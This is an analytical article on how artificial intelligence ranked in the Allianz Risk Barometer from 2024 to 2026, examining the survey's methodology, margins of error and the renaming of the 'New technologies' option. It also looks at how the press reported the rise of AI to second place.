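# Artificial intelligence in the Allianz Risk Barometer, 2024 to 2026

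## How the Risk Barometer is compiled

The Allianz Risk Barometer is a yearly survey in which the German insurer Allianz asks risk managers, insurance brokers and some of its own staff which risks matter most to business. Allianz runs the survey each autumn and publishes the answers as a ranking each January. Fifteen editions have appeared since 2012, each named for the year ahead. In the 2024 edition, artificial intelligence (AI) was one of several examples listed under the option "New technologies", which came 12th that year and 10th in 2025. Allianz renamed the option "Artificial intelligence" for the 2026 edition, when 32% of respondents chose it and it came second. It is hard to judge how much of that climb reflects growing concern and how much reflects the new wording without knowing who answers the survey and how they answer it.

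### The insurer and its reasons

Allianz Commercial, the part of the Allianz Group that runs the survey, insures mid-sized and large companies, along with unusual risks such as offshore wind parks and film productions. According to its website, its gross premium for 2024, the money customers pay for cover, was around €18 billion. In 2023 Allianz combined its global insurer for large companies, Allianz Global Corporate & Specialty (AGCS), with the business-insurance arms of its national subsidiaries under the Allianz Commercial name. Older editions of the survey carry the AGCS name.

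The survey serves Allianz's insurance business fairly directly. *Three lessons from an MD to safeguard your business and yourself* (2021), published in the South African trade magazine COVER, invited readers to take part in the 2022 edition and told them that their answers would help Allianz "work on customized insurance solutions". The results also bring publicity. Allianz issues press releases for individual countries and held a webinar on the 2026 edition in February. The company also sells cover or advice for many of the risks on the list. These commercial interests give no reason to doubt the counts. They are more likely to affect the choice of options and the commentary on the results, since Allianz writes both.

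### Who answers, and how

The respondents are Allianz's customers, brokers who arrange their cover, industry trade organisations, and Allianz's own risk consultants, claims experts, senior managers, and underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026) describes them all as "risk management experts", but its methodology statement does not give the number in each group. This matters because Allianz tends to report the results as the views of companies. The edition's press release, Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026), calls cyber incidents the biggest worry "for companies globally", though an unknown share of the respondents are Allianz employees.

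In its early years, the survey's panel came entirely from within Allianz. Allianz (2012) questioned only AGCS's risk consultants, and Allianz (2013) reported the opinions of 529 insurance experts from across the group. Customers and brokers had joined by the 2017 edition, which had 1,237 respondents (Allianz, 2017). The 2022 edition had 2,650 respondents from 89 countries and territories (Allianz, 2022). Comparisons over the whole life of the survey are therefore unreliable. Only 1% of the consultants in the 2012 survey named information technology as a key concern of their clients, while 42% of the 2026 panel chose cyber incidents. Concern about computer failures and attacks has surely grown, but the respondents and the questionnaire have also changed.

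Respondents largely select themselves. For the 2021 edition, Thokozile Mahlangu, then chief executive of the Insurance Institute of South Africa, shared a link to the online form on Allianz's behalf in a letter published by the magazine COVER (Mahlangu, 2020, *Allianz Risk Barometer 2021 survey invitation*). Any reader could have followed the link. The form took no more than ten minutes, and Allianz promised to treat the answers as confidential and anonymous. Nobody can calculate a response rate for this kind of recruitment because the number of people who saw the invitation is unknown.

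Allianz collects the answers in October and November, about two months before publication, so an edition may not reflect later news. For example, the 2022 survey was due to close on 17 November 2021, nine days before the World Health Organization named the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, so respondents could not have considered Omicron when they judged the risk of a pandemic.

In the questionnaire, each respondent picks an industry they know particularly well, then names up to three risks from a fixed list as the most important. The list had 19 named options plus "Other" in the 2024 and 2025 editions, and has 20 plus "Other" in the 2026 edition. Most options include a few examples in brackets, such as storms, floods, earthquakes and wildfires for "Natural catastrophes". Some risks lead to follow-up questions, which seem to go only to the people who chose those risks.

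The 2024 edition had 3,069 respondents in 92 countries and territories, according to Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer Results appendix 2024* (2024). Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2025) reports 3,778 respondents in 106 countries and territories for the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition had 3,338 respondents in 97 countries and territories, with 44% answering for large companies, 24% for mid-sized ones and 31% for smaller ones.

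| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey period | Oct–Nov 2023 | Oct–Nov 2024 | Oct–Nov 2025 |
| Respondents | 3,069 | 3,778 | 3,338 |
| Countries and territories | 92 | 106 | 97 |
| Industry sectors | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| Large companies (revenue above $500 million) | 1,340 (44%) | 1,747 (46%) | 1,471 (44%) |
| Mid-sized companies ($100 million to $500 million) | 792 (26%) | 936 (25%) | 816 (24%) |
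| Smaller companies (below $100 million) | 937 (30%) | 1,095 (29%) | 1,051 (31%) |

The mix of company sizes hardly changes from year to year, which makes the three editions easier to compare. The geographical mix is more uneven. In the 2024 edition, 1,442 respondents (47%) were from Europe, including 454 from Germany, while 252 were from the United States and 100 from China. Allianz calculates the global figures as a percentage of all respondents and mentions no weighting by the size of each economy, so German respondents together count for nearly twice as much as American respondents in the global ranking.

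Allianz publishes a separate table for a country or an industry only if at least 15 people answered for it. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer Results appendix 2025* (2025) includes a top ten for Burundi, based on 16 respondents, in which five risks share sixth place with 13%, or two respondents, each. In Ivory Coast, with 17 respondents, political risks came first with six votes. The national rankings that local newspapers report can therefore depend on very few answers, although larger panels, such as Germany's, are more reliable.

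### Share and rank

Allianz publishes a share and a rank for every risk. The share is the percentage of respondents who included the risk among their choices. The rank orders the risks by share, and when two risks round to the same percentage, Allianz places the one with more votes higher.

Respondents can each choose up to three risks, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The total was about 270% in 2024 and about 274% in both 2025 and 2026. That is roughly 2.7 choices per person, so most respondents evidently use all three. Because the total barely changes, when some risks gain share, others lose it. A risk can therefore lose share even if nobody has become less worried about it, because another risk has replaced it in some people's top three.

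A risk's share and rank don't always move together. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the share for changes in legislation and regulation rose from 19% to 25%, one of the largest movements in the table, but the risk stayed in 4th place because the three above it still had higher shares. Political risks and violence kept a 14% share but fell from 8th to 9th when market developments, a category that includes new competitors and stagnating markets, rose from 13% to 14% and received slightly more votes. Allianz's arrows for risers and fallers follow the rank, so in 2025 legislation got a flat arrow and political risks a downward one.

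How far a risk moves in rank also depends on how close its share is to those of the risks around it. In 2024, three risks had the same rounded share, 19%, and were ranked 4th, 5th and 6th by vote count, so a handful of votes could have changed their order. Share is nearly always a better measure than rank of how opinion has changed.

Even the share is comparable between years only if the option stays the same, and Allianz edits the list. For example, the share choosing legislation and regulation rose in 2025, but the examples in brackets had also changed. In 2024 they were tariffs, economic sanctions, protectionism and the break-up of the eurozone. In 2025 Allianz replaced most of these with new directives and sustainability requirements. Allianz attributed the increase to regulatory developments in sustainability and new technologies, which may well be right, since European companies were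 facing new reporting duties at the time. But if respondents saw the same examples as those printed in the results tables, people worried about sustainability reporting also had a much more obvious option to choose in 2025 than in 2024.

Splitting an option can distort year-to-year comparisons even more. The 2025 list contained "Environmental risks", with pollution and biodiversity among its examples, and it came 17th with 6%. The 2026 list replaces it with "Biodiversity and nature risks" (4%), which Allianz marks as new, and "Pollution event" (1%), which Allianz compares with the old option's 17th place. "Pollution event" therefore appears to have fallen to 20th, though much of that fall is probably due to the split. Allianz Commercial acknowledges the general problem on the web page for the 2026 edition, where a chart of the past ten years leaves out some risks because "risks and categorizations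 have changed over time".

### What a choice records

A vote in the Risk Barometer records that a respondent considers a risk one of the three most important for an industry. It does not record how likely the respondent thinks the risk is, or how much money a company would lose if it occurred. One respondent might choose fire because a single blaze could destroy a factory, while another might choose cyber incidents because small attacks happen every week, and both votes would count the same. A respondent's three choices also count equally, even if one worries them more than the others.

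For its 2026 Global Risk Report, the United Nations questioned 1,300 people across 155 countries and, unlike the Risk Barometer, asked when they expected a risk to materialise. It could therefore report that 36% expected a large-scale war within one year. The Risk Barometer's ranking does not support statements of that kind. AI's 32% share does not mean a 32% chance of harm, nor that respondents expect AI to cost companies more than natural catastrophes, which had 21%.

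A different kind of study offers some evidence that the risks businesses mention can differ from those experts consider severe. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with severity ratings from 272 specialists who had taken part in a Delphi study, which polls experts in several rounds. The rank correlation was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28), so the data showed no clear relation in either direction. No company acknowledged the centralisation of power, although the experts placed it among the five most severe risks. Companies' acknowledgements are not survey votes, and the study compared kinds of AI risk with one another rather than AI with fire or flood, but the result is still a reason not to read the Risk Barometer as a measure of danger.

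### How large a change has to be

Suppose, for a moment, that the respondents were a random sample of all risk experts. Chance alone would then make a share wobble from one edition to the next, and standard statistics gives the size of the wobble. For the difference between a risk's shares in two editions, the 95% margin of error is

margin of error = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, written as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. The factor 1.96 sets the level of confidence: if one drew fresh random samples again and again, the observed difference would land within this margin of the true one about 95 times in 100.

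For legislation and regulation, p₁ is 0.19 with 3,069 respondents and p₂ is 0.25 with 3,778. The margin is about 2.0 percentage points, so the 6-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. For political risks, with 14% in both editions, the margin is about 1.7 points. The category fell from 8th to 9th because another risk rose by one point, a change that could easily be due to chance. The formula compares one risk across two editions, not two risks within one edition, where the same people produce both shares. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, since the true difference between two published percentages can be almost a point larger or smaller than it looks.

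The respondents are not a random sample, though, so the formula's result is best treated as a minimum estimate of the error. The formula covers only random sampling error. It leaves out differences between people who choose to answer an insurer's questionnaire and those who don't, the possibility that ten colleagues in one brokerage answer alike because they have all read the same briefing, and the effect of any change in the wording. But if many of the same people answer every year, the random part of the error should be somewhat smaller than the formula gives. Allianz does not publish how many do.

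Changes in the makeup of the panel can also affect the results, some much less than others. Africa and the Middle East accounted for about 16% of respondents in 2024, inferred from the other regions' totals, and 18% in 2025. Even if respondents there chose a risk 20 points more often than those elsewhere, that shift would move its global share by only about half a point. The balance between customers, brokers and Allianz staff could have a larger effect. In a hypothetical case where employees went from a fifth of the panel one year to two fifths the next, and chose a risk 20 points more often than everyone else, its share would rise by 4 points even if nobody changed their mind. A swing that large seems unlikely, but an outsider cannot rule it out without the actual split.

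## The 2024 and 2025 editions: AI as one example of "new technologies"

Allianz had listed AI among the examples for the new technologies category by the 2017 edition, long before AI became a separate option. Respondents chose the category more often in the late 2010s than in 2024 or 2025. In 2019 the category ranked 7th with 19%, nearly twice its 2025 share.

### The category before 2024

New technologies came 19th in the 2015 edition, with 3%, then jumped to 11th with 10% in 2016. Allianz Commercial described the category in 2016 as the "impact of increasing interconnectivity and innovation", without mentioning AI, and wrote about 3D printing, driverless cars and smart factories. A change elsewhere in the questionnaire may have contributed to the jump. Allianz had just merged two options, market stagnation and intensified competition, into "Market developments", and acknowledged that the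 merger partly explained that option's rise to 2nd place. Respondents who would previously have chosen both could now use their second vote on another risk.

| Edition | Rank | Share | Examples given for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11th | 10% | Interconnectivity, innovation |
| 2017 | 10th | 12% | Interconnectivity, nanotechnology, AI, 3D printing, drones |
| 2018 | 7th | 15% | Interconnectivity, nanotechnology, AI, 3D printing, drones |
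| 2019 | 7th | 19% | Interconnectivity, nanotechnology, AI, 3D printing, autonomous vehicles, blockchain |
| 2023 | 14th | 6% | AI, connected or autonomous vehicles, electric vehicles, nanotechnology, blockchain, 5G |
| 2024 | 12th | 9% | AI, connected or autonomous vehicles, lithium-ion batteries, electric vehicles, Metaverse |
| 2025 | 10th | 10% | AI, connected or autonomous machines |

In 2017, AI was the third example listed under "new technologies", after interconnectivity and nanotechnology. The category's share of answers was 12% overall and 30% among telecommunications, technology and IT companies, although the latter figure was based on only 60 answers. The overall share rose to 15% in 2018, according to Allianz (2018). In the accompanying press release, Allianz (2018) attributed the rise to companies recognising that innovations such as AI and autonomous mobility could create new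 liabilities and larger losses.

AI was probably not the main reason for the 19% share in 2019. Allianz Commercial illustrated the category with the spread of internet-connected devices in homes and factories, and with the drone sightings that had led to the cancellation of about 1,000 flights at London's Gatwick airport the month before. AI did appear in a follow-up question about which technologies had the greatest risk potential, alongside autonomous vehicles and blockchain, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. In the next edition, respondents to that question ranked AI first, ahead of digital platforms (Allianz, 2020), and Allianz moved AI to the front of its examples for the category. Even so, the category as a whole fell to 9th that year.

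Allianz treated the category as a measure of concern about AI well before renaming it. *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Allianz's report on the technology's benefits and dangers, states that "AI and other forms of new technology" already ranked as the seventh top business risk. That is literally correct, but it gives AI more prominence than the survey option did, where AI was still one example among several.

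After 2020 the category kept falling, to 11th in 2021, 12th in 2022 and 14th in 2023. Its share fell from 9% in 2022 to the 6% reported in Allianz (2023). Competition from other risks probably explains much of the decline. Pandemics, which 1% of the panel had chosen in 2017 under the heading "Health issues", came 2nd in 2021. For 2023 Allianz added "Energy crisis" to the list, and 22% chose it, while the share for macroeconomic developments such as inflation rose from 11% to 25%. Most established options, even cyber incidents, lost share as a result.

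The older shares are not quite comparable with the recent ones, because in the earlier years respondents could answer for two industries and Allianz calculated the shares as a percentage of answers, not of people. In 2018, for example, 1,911 people gave 2,376 answers. The difference in method could shift a share a little, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 19% to 6%.

The low point came in the 2023 edition, whose survey period ended just as OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Practically all respondents answered before the release, so the 2024 edition was the first that could reflect ChatGPT's effect.

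### The 2024 edition: 12th with 9%

In the 2024 edition, 9% of respondents, or roughly 276 people, chose new technologies. The results appendix lists the category's examples as "artificial intelligence, connected / autonomous vehicles, lithium-ion batteries, electric vehicles, Metaverse" (Allianz, 2024), where "Metaverse" refers to shared virtual worlds. A respondent could have chosen this category out of concern about battery fires in a warehouse, self-driving vehicles or AI making lending decisions. Anywhere from almost none to all of the 276 could have chosen it because of AI.

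The 9% could also understate concern about AI, because respondents could express that concern by choosing other options. Someone who feared that criminals would use AI to break into company networks would naturally choose cyber incidents. A company preparing for new AI laws might choose changes in legislation and regulation, and one expecting a cheaper AI-based competitor might choose market developments. The category therefore included votes unrelated to AI and missed votes motivated by it, and the published figures can't be used to correct for either problem.

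Allianz's commentary spread AI widely across the list. The main report had a chapter on each of the ten highest risks, so new technologies, in 12th place, did not get one. Allianz (2024) instead discussed AI mainly as a tool for cyber criminals. Hackers were starting to use AI language models to speed up and expand ransomware attacks, in which they lock a company's data and demand payment. They were also using the models to write new malicious software and to produce convincing fraudulent emails and deep fakes (realistic but fabricated images, video or audio). Allianz expected such attacks to multiply during 2024.

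The other mentions were shorter. In the entry on changes in legislation and regulation (4th), Allianz noted that emerging AI rules were on companies' "risk radars". It also named uncertainty about how far AI would transform each industry as one of three shifts behind the rise of market developments from 11th to 9th. Allianz also discussed lithium-ion batteries under "Fire, explosion", as a growing fire hazard.

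The increase from 6% to 9% is unlikely to be due to chance. With 2,712 respondents in 2023 and 3,069 in 2024, the 95% margin of error for the change is about 1.4 percentage points. ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, given the timing. But Allianz had also changed the category's examples, removing nanotechnology, blockchain and 5G and adding batteries and the Metaverse. The share for the energy crisis also fell from 22% to 12%, which freed votes for other risks. The rise only returned the category to its 2022 share.

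### The 2025 edition: 10th with 10%

For the 2025 edition, Allianz cut the examples to "artificial intelligence, connected / autonomous machines". It dropped batteries, electric vehicles and the Metaverse, and replaced "vehicles" with "machines". This brought the option much closer to a question about AI, though a respondent could still choose it because of a factory robot or a networked pump.

The share rose by one point, from 9% of 3,069 respondents to 10% of 3,778. The margin of error is

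1.96 × √[ (0.09 × 0.91)/3,069 + (0.10 × 0.90)/3,778 ] ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% range for the true change therefore runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 2.4 points, so the published rise is within sampling noise. Even allowing for rounding, the increase would exceed the margin only if it was really closer to two points than to one.

The change of label makes even a flat share hard to interpret. With a shorter list of examples, the category may have lost some votes from people worried about batteries or electric cars and gained others from people worried about AI. If so, concern about AI could have grown even though the total barely moved. It is equally possible that respondents paid little attention to the examples and that opinion hardly changed.

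New technologies rose from 12th to 10th mainly because the shortage of skilled workers and the energy crisis fell below them in 2025, to 11th and 13th. Both of those risks had 12% in 2024, so a 10% share would still have put new technologies 12th that year.

Large companies were more likely than others to choose the category. Allianz (2025) reported that 12% of them chose it, placing it 9th, both the same as the year before. That implies a share of about 8% for mid-sized and smaller companies combined, and the category did not make the top ten for smaller companies. This may be because larger companies were further along in using AI, or simply because they had fewer pressing worries, such as inflation and finding staff, which ranked higher among small firms.

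In several countries the category ranked well above its global position. It was 5th in the United Kingdom, 6th in the United States and Japan, 8th in Australia, 9th in Canada and Italy, and 10th in Colombia. It had not been in the top ten in Japan, Canada, Italy or Colombia the year before. In the 2024 edition it also tied for 8th in Greece with 11%, though that was only four of 35 respondents.

### The reasons Allianz gave

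Once the category was in the top ten, Allianz gave it a chapter, which it also published as an article. Allianz (2025) was almost entirely about AI and hardly mentioned connected or autonomous machines. It mainly argued that companies were adopting AI faster than regulation and risk controls could keep up. It cited a 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 65% of companies said they regularly used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, nearly double the figure ten months earlier. Daniel Muller, who follows emerging risks at Allianz Commercial, said companies had little choice, since those that hesitated risked falling behind competitors. He was partly concerned that companies would use too little AI, which is a different risk from the harm AI might do.

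Rishi Baviskar, the company's global head of cyber risk consulting, said that criminals and states were using AI to cause disruption and spread misinformation, and that the technology also raised questions about employees, ethics and privacy. He stressed that AI could also help defend against cyber attacks. Half of the respondents to a separate question saw more benefits than risks in AI for their industry.

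The third reason was energy. Michael Bruch, head of risk advisory services at Allianz Commercial, said AI could help cut emissions, for example by making electricity generation and transmission more efficient, but needed a lot of computing power. Allianz cited outside estimates that generative AI used around 33 times as much energy per task as other software, and that Google's greenhouse gas emissions were almost 50% higher in 2023 than in 2019, largely because of data centres. It also warned that North America could face blackouts if the grid could not keep up with demand.

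These concerns are plausible, but they are the views of Allianz's specialists, and the published results do not show that respondents chose new technologies for the same reasons. Energy demand seems the least likely reason, since a risk manager worried about power cuts could choose "Critical infrastructure blackouts", and one worried about emissions could choose climate change. As in 2024, Allianz also discussed AI under other risks. It described cyber risk as "exacerbated by rapid development of AI" and warned of a possible "regulatory Wild West" in the United States around AI and cryptocurrencies.

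### How the 2025 result reached the press

Allianz's press release of 15 January 2025 gave little attention to the category's rise (Allianz, 2025). Its headline featured cyber incidents and climate change, and it mentioned AI only in connection with cyber attacks and regulation. It called climate change the biggest riser for moving from 7th to 5th, although new technologies had also gained two places and both categories' shares had risen by one point.

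The German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung gave AI more prominence. Its article *Artificial Intelligence a growing risk for companies* (2025) opened with AI and reported that new technologies such as AI had entered the top ten "for the first time". But the category had been in the top ten in every edition from 2017 to 2020, ranking 10th in 2017. Allianz's article on the category correctly described the result as a return to the top ten after five years.

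The mistake is understandable, because elsewhere in the same report Allianz marked the category "NEW" and called it "a new entry in the top 10 global risks for 2025", meaning only that it had been outside the top ten in 2024. A reporter working from the summary pages, or from remarks at the press conference that Börsen-Zeitung covered, could easily think the risk had never been in the top ten before.

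The headline also overstated the survey result, since the option still covered more than AI and its share had risen by only one point. Much of Börsen-Zeitung's reporting on AI came instead from Jens Krickhahn, head of the cyber division at Allianz Commercial, who expected criminals to automate attacks completely. He wanted companies to let AI defence systems act without waiting for a human, and said damage was on average 1,000 times higher when AI could only detect an attack. The newspaper did not explain how Allianz arrived at that figure.

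## The 2026 edition: AI gets its own category and ranks second

AI came second in the 2026 edition, chosen by 32% of respondents. Cyber incidents came first with 42%, and business interruption, which had been in the top two for a decade, fell to third with 29%. In its January press release, Allianz Commercial called AI the biggest riser of the year. Ludovic Subran, Allianz's chief economist, repeated the previous year's argument that adoption was outpacing regulation, and added that workforces were often not ready either.

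According to Allianz Commercial, 1,084 people answered the follow-up questions about AI, 1,395 the one about cyber security and 970 the one about supply chains. These counts are 32.5%, 41.8% and 29.1% of the 3,338 respondents, which match the published shares, so the counts are very probably the numbers of people who chose each risk. If so, AI finished 114 votes, or 3.4 percentage points, ahead of business interruption. The 95% margin of error for the gap between two risks with shares of this size in one edition is at most about 2.7 points, so AI's second place is unlikely to be due to chance.

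### Results by company size, region and country

Among both large and mid-sized companies, business interruption ranked second and AI third, Allianz Commercial reports. Among smaller companies, 36% chose AI, almost as many as the 38% who chose cyber incidents, while business interruption ranked fourth with 21%.

Smaller companies cast about 378 of the 1,084 votes for AI. That leaves about 706 votes from the 2,287 large and mid-sized companies, or 31%. The same calculation gives business interruption about 33%, so AI's second place in the global ranking depends on the smaller companies' votes.

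The pattern had been the reverse in 2025, when large companies were more likely to choose new technologies. Michael Bruch of Allianz Commercial said smaller firms would find AI's risks harder to manage because they have fewer resources. The new wording may also have mattered more to smaller firms, since a small accountancy firm, for example, has little reason to worry about autonomous machines but may well have staff who use a chatbot.

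AI ranked 2nd in the Americas, Asia Pacific, and Africa and the Middle East, and 3rd in Europe. The rise was especially large in Africa and the Middle East, where new technologies had not been in the top ten in 2025. Allianz reports that AI was among the top five risks in almost every industry.

AI ranked first in seven countries: Australia, Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Greece, Hungary and Mexico. It ranked second in India and Portugal, third in Singapore and fifth in Spain. It also ranked second in Allianz Commercial's Swiss results. For some other countries, the 2025 and 2026 ranks are directly comparable.

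| Country | New technologies, 2025 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 8th | 1st |
| Colombia | 10th | 1st |
| United Kingdom | 5th | 2nd |
| China | Outside the top ten | 2nd |
| South Africa | Outside the top ten | 3rd |
| United States | 6th | 4th |
| Canada | 9th | 4th |
| Italy | 9th | 4th |
| France | Outside the top ten | 8th |

The category gained two places in the United States and three in the United Kingdom, compared with eight globally. It already ranked 6th and 5th in those countries and had less room to climb, so the smaller gains don't show that concern grew less there. American and British respondents may have largely treated the old option as a question about AI, in which case the new name would have made less difference to them, but ranks alone can't confirm this.

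In Germany, AI ranked 4th with 26%, six points below its global share. *Cyber dominiert, KI holt auf* (Fiedler, 2026), an article on a German insurance trade site, reports this figure and a German panel of about 400 people.

AI's rank in Japan is harder to determine. Cyber incidents, natural catastrophes, business interruption and political risks took the first four places there, so AI was joint 4th at best. New technologies ranked 6th in 2025, and Allianz does not list AI among the risks that rose in Japan, which suggests that it did not climb from 6th. But that list may be incomplete, because Allianz also leaves AI off its list of risks that rose in Germany, where AI's 4th place was almost certainly a rise.

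### The change of name

Allianz disclosed the renaming in a short note on the second page of the full report. The two options were quite different.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Name | New technologies | Artificial intelligence |
| Examples | Risk impact of artificial intelligence; connected or autonomous machines | Implementation challenges; liability exposures; misinformation or disinformation |
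| Rank | 10th | 2nd |
| Share | 10% | 32% |

AI moved from the bracketed examples into the category's name, and the mention of autonomous machines was dropped. The new examples are all ways AI could harm a company: a project might fail, a customer might sue over an automated decision, or someone might spread a convincing fake video of the chief executive. In 2025, respondents with any of these worries had to recognise that their worry counted as a "risk impact" of AI.

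The note makes the change look smaller than it was because it gives AI as the old category's only example. It quotes the old option as "New technologies (e.g., risk impact of artificial intelligence)", but the 2025 label also included connected and autonomous machines.

Elsewhere Allianz treats the two categories as one. The AI chapter from Allianz Commercial includes a ranking history under the heading "Artificial intelligence": 11th in 2021, then 12th, 14th, 12th, 10th and 2nd in 2026. All but the last are ranks for new technologies. By contrast, Allianz marked "Biodiversity and nature risks" as new after splitting the old environmental option.

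The same chapter calls 2nd place AI's "highest-ever position". This is true if the old category's rankings are counted as AI's, but AI had no ranking of its own before 2026. Starting the history in 2021 also leaves out the old category's peak of 7th in 2018 and 2019. Compared with that category's 19% share in 2019, the increase is 13 points instead of 22, although the question was different then too.

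Allianz repeated the comparison ten months later in a press release of 19 November, published as LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), calling AI's move from 10th to 2nd the "largest year-on-year rise of any risk category".

### Where the votes came from

Because the shares added up to about 274% in both years, AI could gain 22 points only if other options lost votes.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2026 share | 2025 share | Change in points |
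|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyber incidents | 42% | 38% | +4 |
| 2 | Artificial intelligence (2025: New technologies) | 32% | 10% | +22 |
| 3 | Business interruption | 29% | 31% | −2 |
| 4 | Changes in legislation and regulation | 26% | 25% | +1 |
| 5 | Natural catastrophes | 21% | 29% | −8 |
| 6 | Climate change | 19% | 19% | 0 |
| 7 | Political risks and violence | 15% | 14% | +1 |
| 8 | Macroeconomic developments | 14% | 15% | −1 |
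| 9 | Fire, explosion | 13% | 17% | −4 |
| 10 | Market developments | 13% | 14% | −1 |
| 11 | Critical infrastructure blackouts | 8% | 9% | −1 |
| 12 | Talent or labour issues (2025: Shortage of skilled workforce) | 8% | 9% | −1 |
| 13 | Energy crisis | 6% | 8% | −2 |
| 14 | Theft, fraud, corruption | 5% | 7% | −2 |
| 15 | Insolvency | 5% | 6% | −1 |
| 16 | Loss of reputation or brand value | 4% | 7% | −3 |
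| 17 and 20 | Biodiversity and nature risks (4%); Pollution event (1%) (2025: Environmental risks) | 5% | 6% | −1 |
| 18 | Product recall, quality management, serial defects | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| 19 | Human health risk (2025: Pandemic outbreak) | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| – | Other | 2% | 3% | −1 |

Four options gained a total of 28 points, and the rest lost 28, including a combined 12 for natural catastrophes and fire. These are net changes between two panels, so they do not show that people who chose natural catastrophes in 2025 chose AI in 2026. Some of them may have switched to cyber incidents while other respondents switched from business interruption to AI, and many respondents probably took part in only one of the surveys.

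Assuming that AI took the same proportion of votes from every other option helps to separate its effect on those risks from changes of their own. All the options except new technologies totalled 264 points in 2025, and the same group, without AI, totalled 242 in 2026, a fall of about 8%. A fall of that size would have taken business interruption from 31% to about 28%, natural catastrophes to about 27% and cyber incidents to about 35%. Business interruption actually got 29%, so AI's arrival is enough to explain its fall from the top two. Natural catastrophes got only 21%, while cyber incidents rose to 42%.

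Something else must therefore have reduced the vote for natural catastrophes. Allianz Commercial points to a quieter hurricane season in 2025, which is plausible. Allianz had also edited the labels again. Allianz Commercial's 2025 results appendix lists "extreme weather events" among the examples for natural catastrophes. In 2026 Allianz moved extreme weather to climate change, where it replaced global warming. This may have moved some votes to climate change, which kept its 19% while most other options lost share. Even so, the two options together fell from 48 points to 40.

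### How much the wording could explain

AI's rise from 10% to 32% is too large to be sampling noise, since the margin of error for the change is about 1.8 points. A different mix of respondents is also an unlikely cause, because even a large increase in the proportion of Allianz employees would probably add only a few points. The more likely explanations are a real increase in concern, the new wording, or both.

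The new wording could have led respondents to record existing worries about AI under a different option. In 2025, someone concerned about fake videos might have chosen loss of reputation, and someone concerned about AI-assisted fraud might have chosen theft or cyber incidents. Reputation and theft lost a combined 5 points in 2026, which fits this explanation. But cyber incidents, legislation and political risks, which could also have included worries about AI, gained a combined 6 points. These five options and market developments totaled 105 points in both years. Unless growing fears of hacking, tariffs and war offset a large loss of AI-related votes, reclassification explains only a small part of the jump.

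The other possibility is that the new name made AI easier to notice. A respondent skimming some 20 options might pass over "New technologies" but stop at "Artificial intelligence", a subject they had been reading about all year. These extra votes could come from any other risk, including floods and fires, so the published totals cannot rule out this explanation.

Other changes to the list are weak evidence against a large effect. The skilled workforce option's share fell by only one point when Allianz renamed it, and the pandemic option stayed at 3% when it became "Human health risk". Allianz shortened the new technologies label for the 2025 edition, making AI more prominent, and that option's share rose by only one point. These comparisons are imperfect because none of the changes put a much-discussed subject into an option's name for the first time.

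There are better reasons to think that much of the rise was real. The old label already named AI first, so people who considered it a top-three risk in autumn 2024 had an obvious option to choose. If the change in wording explains half of the 22-point increase, 21% of the 2025 panel would have chosen the option had it been called "Artificial intelligence". That would mean that for each person who chose new technologies, at least one other passed over the option because of its name. That seems a lot for a panel of risk professionals, though it is not impossible in a quick online form.

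The survey has also recorded large jumps that were clearly real, such as the rise of pandemics to 2nd place in 2021.

Cyber incidents gained 4 points even though AI was taking votes from the list as a whole, which suggests that respondents were more worried about technology in general. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because some very costly cyber attacks also happened in 2025. One halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, at an estimated cost of up to £2.1 billion.

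Allianz could have measured the effect of the wording with a split-sample test, showing the old label to a random half of the respondents in autumn 2025 and the new label to the other half. Any difference between the halves, beyond sampling noise, would have been due to the wording, and the rest of the increase to changes in opinion or in the panel. No such test is known. Some real increase seems very likely, but the two editions' figures cannot show whether it was closer to 5 points or to 20.

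### How the press reported the result

Much of the coverage stayed close to Allianz's press release. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Cyber remains top business risk but A.I. fastest riser in second place* (2026) reprinted it, and the shipping site Maritime Professional ran a nearly identical copy of Allianz Commercial's American version. Reinsurance News paraphrased the release, as did the South African trade publication Engineering News in *Cyber risks remain top business risk, but AI bumps business interruption*. Engineering News made at least one small error, changing Allianz's figure for cyber's lead over AI from 10% to "more than 10%". The response counts suggest a lead of about 9.3 points.

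Two American trade publications summarised the results on the day they came out. Carrier Management (2026) mostly listed the top risks, while Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Threats Dominate Global Risk Landscape as AI Emergence Reshapes 2026 Outlook* (2026) also drew on the full report and compared the ranking with the one from a decade earlier. Insurance Business' headline, *AI vaults to second-biggest business threat in Allianz Risk Barometer*, overstates the finding, since the ranking does not measure the size of a threat.

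Other outlets related the ranking to their readers' own country or industry. Fiedler included the German figures, in which cyber's share rose from 47% to 52%. Asia Insurance Post gave results for Asia Pacific, and Daily Guardian's *Cyber tops business risks as AI surges in Asia*, from the Philippines, noted that many large Asian companies had less insurance than their Western counterparts. The electronics site eeNews Europe presented Allianz Commercial's findings as a guide to where companies were likely to direct investment and design work. None of these additions explained how Allianz had produced AI's jump from 10th to 2nd.

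The renaming seems to have gone largely unnoticed. Fiedler does not mention it, and Carrier Management and Insurance Business both give 10th as AI's own rank in 2025. Allianz left it out of its global press release and the methodology statement on Allianz Commercial's web page for the edition. It is also missing from Allianz Commercial's Australian press release, which reports that AI rose from 8th to 1st in that country. A reporter would have had to open the full report to learn that the category had a new name, and then look up the 2025 edition to learn that the old category also covered autonomous machines.

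## What respondents feared, compared with insurance claims and other surveys

The 1,084 people who chose AI in the 2026 edition may have had very different worries. Allianz Commercial sorts these worries into three groups but does not publish how many respondents had worries in each group.

### The worries Allianz describes

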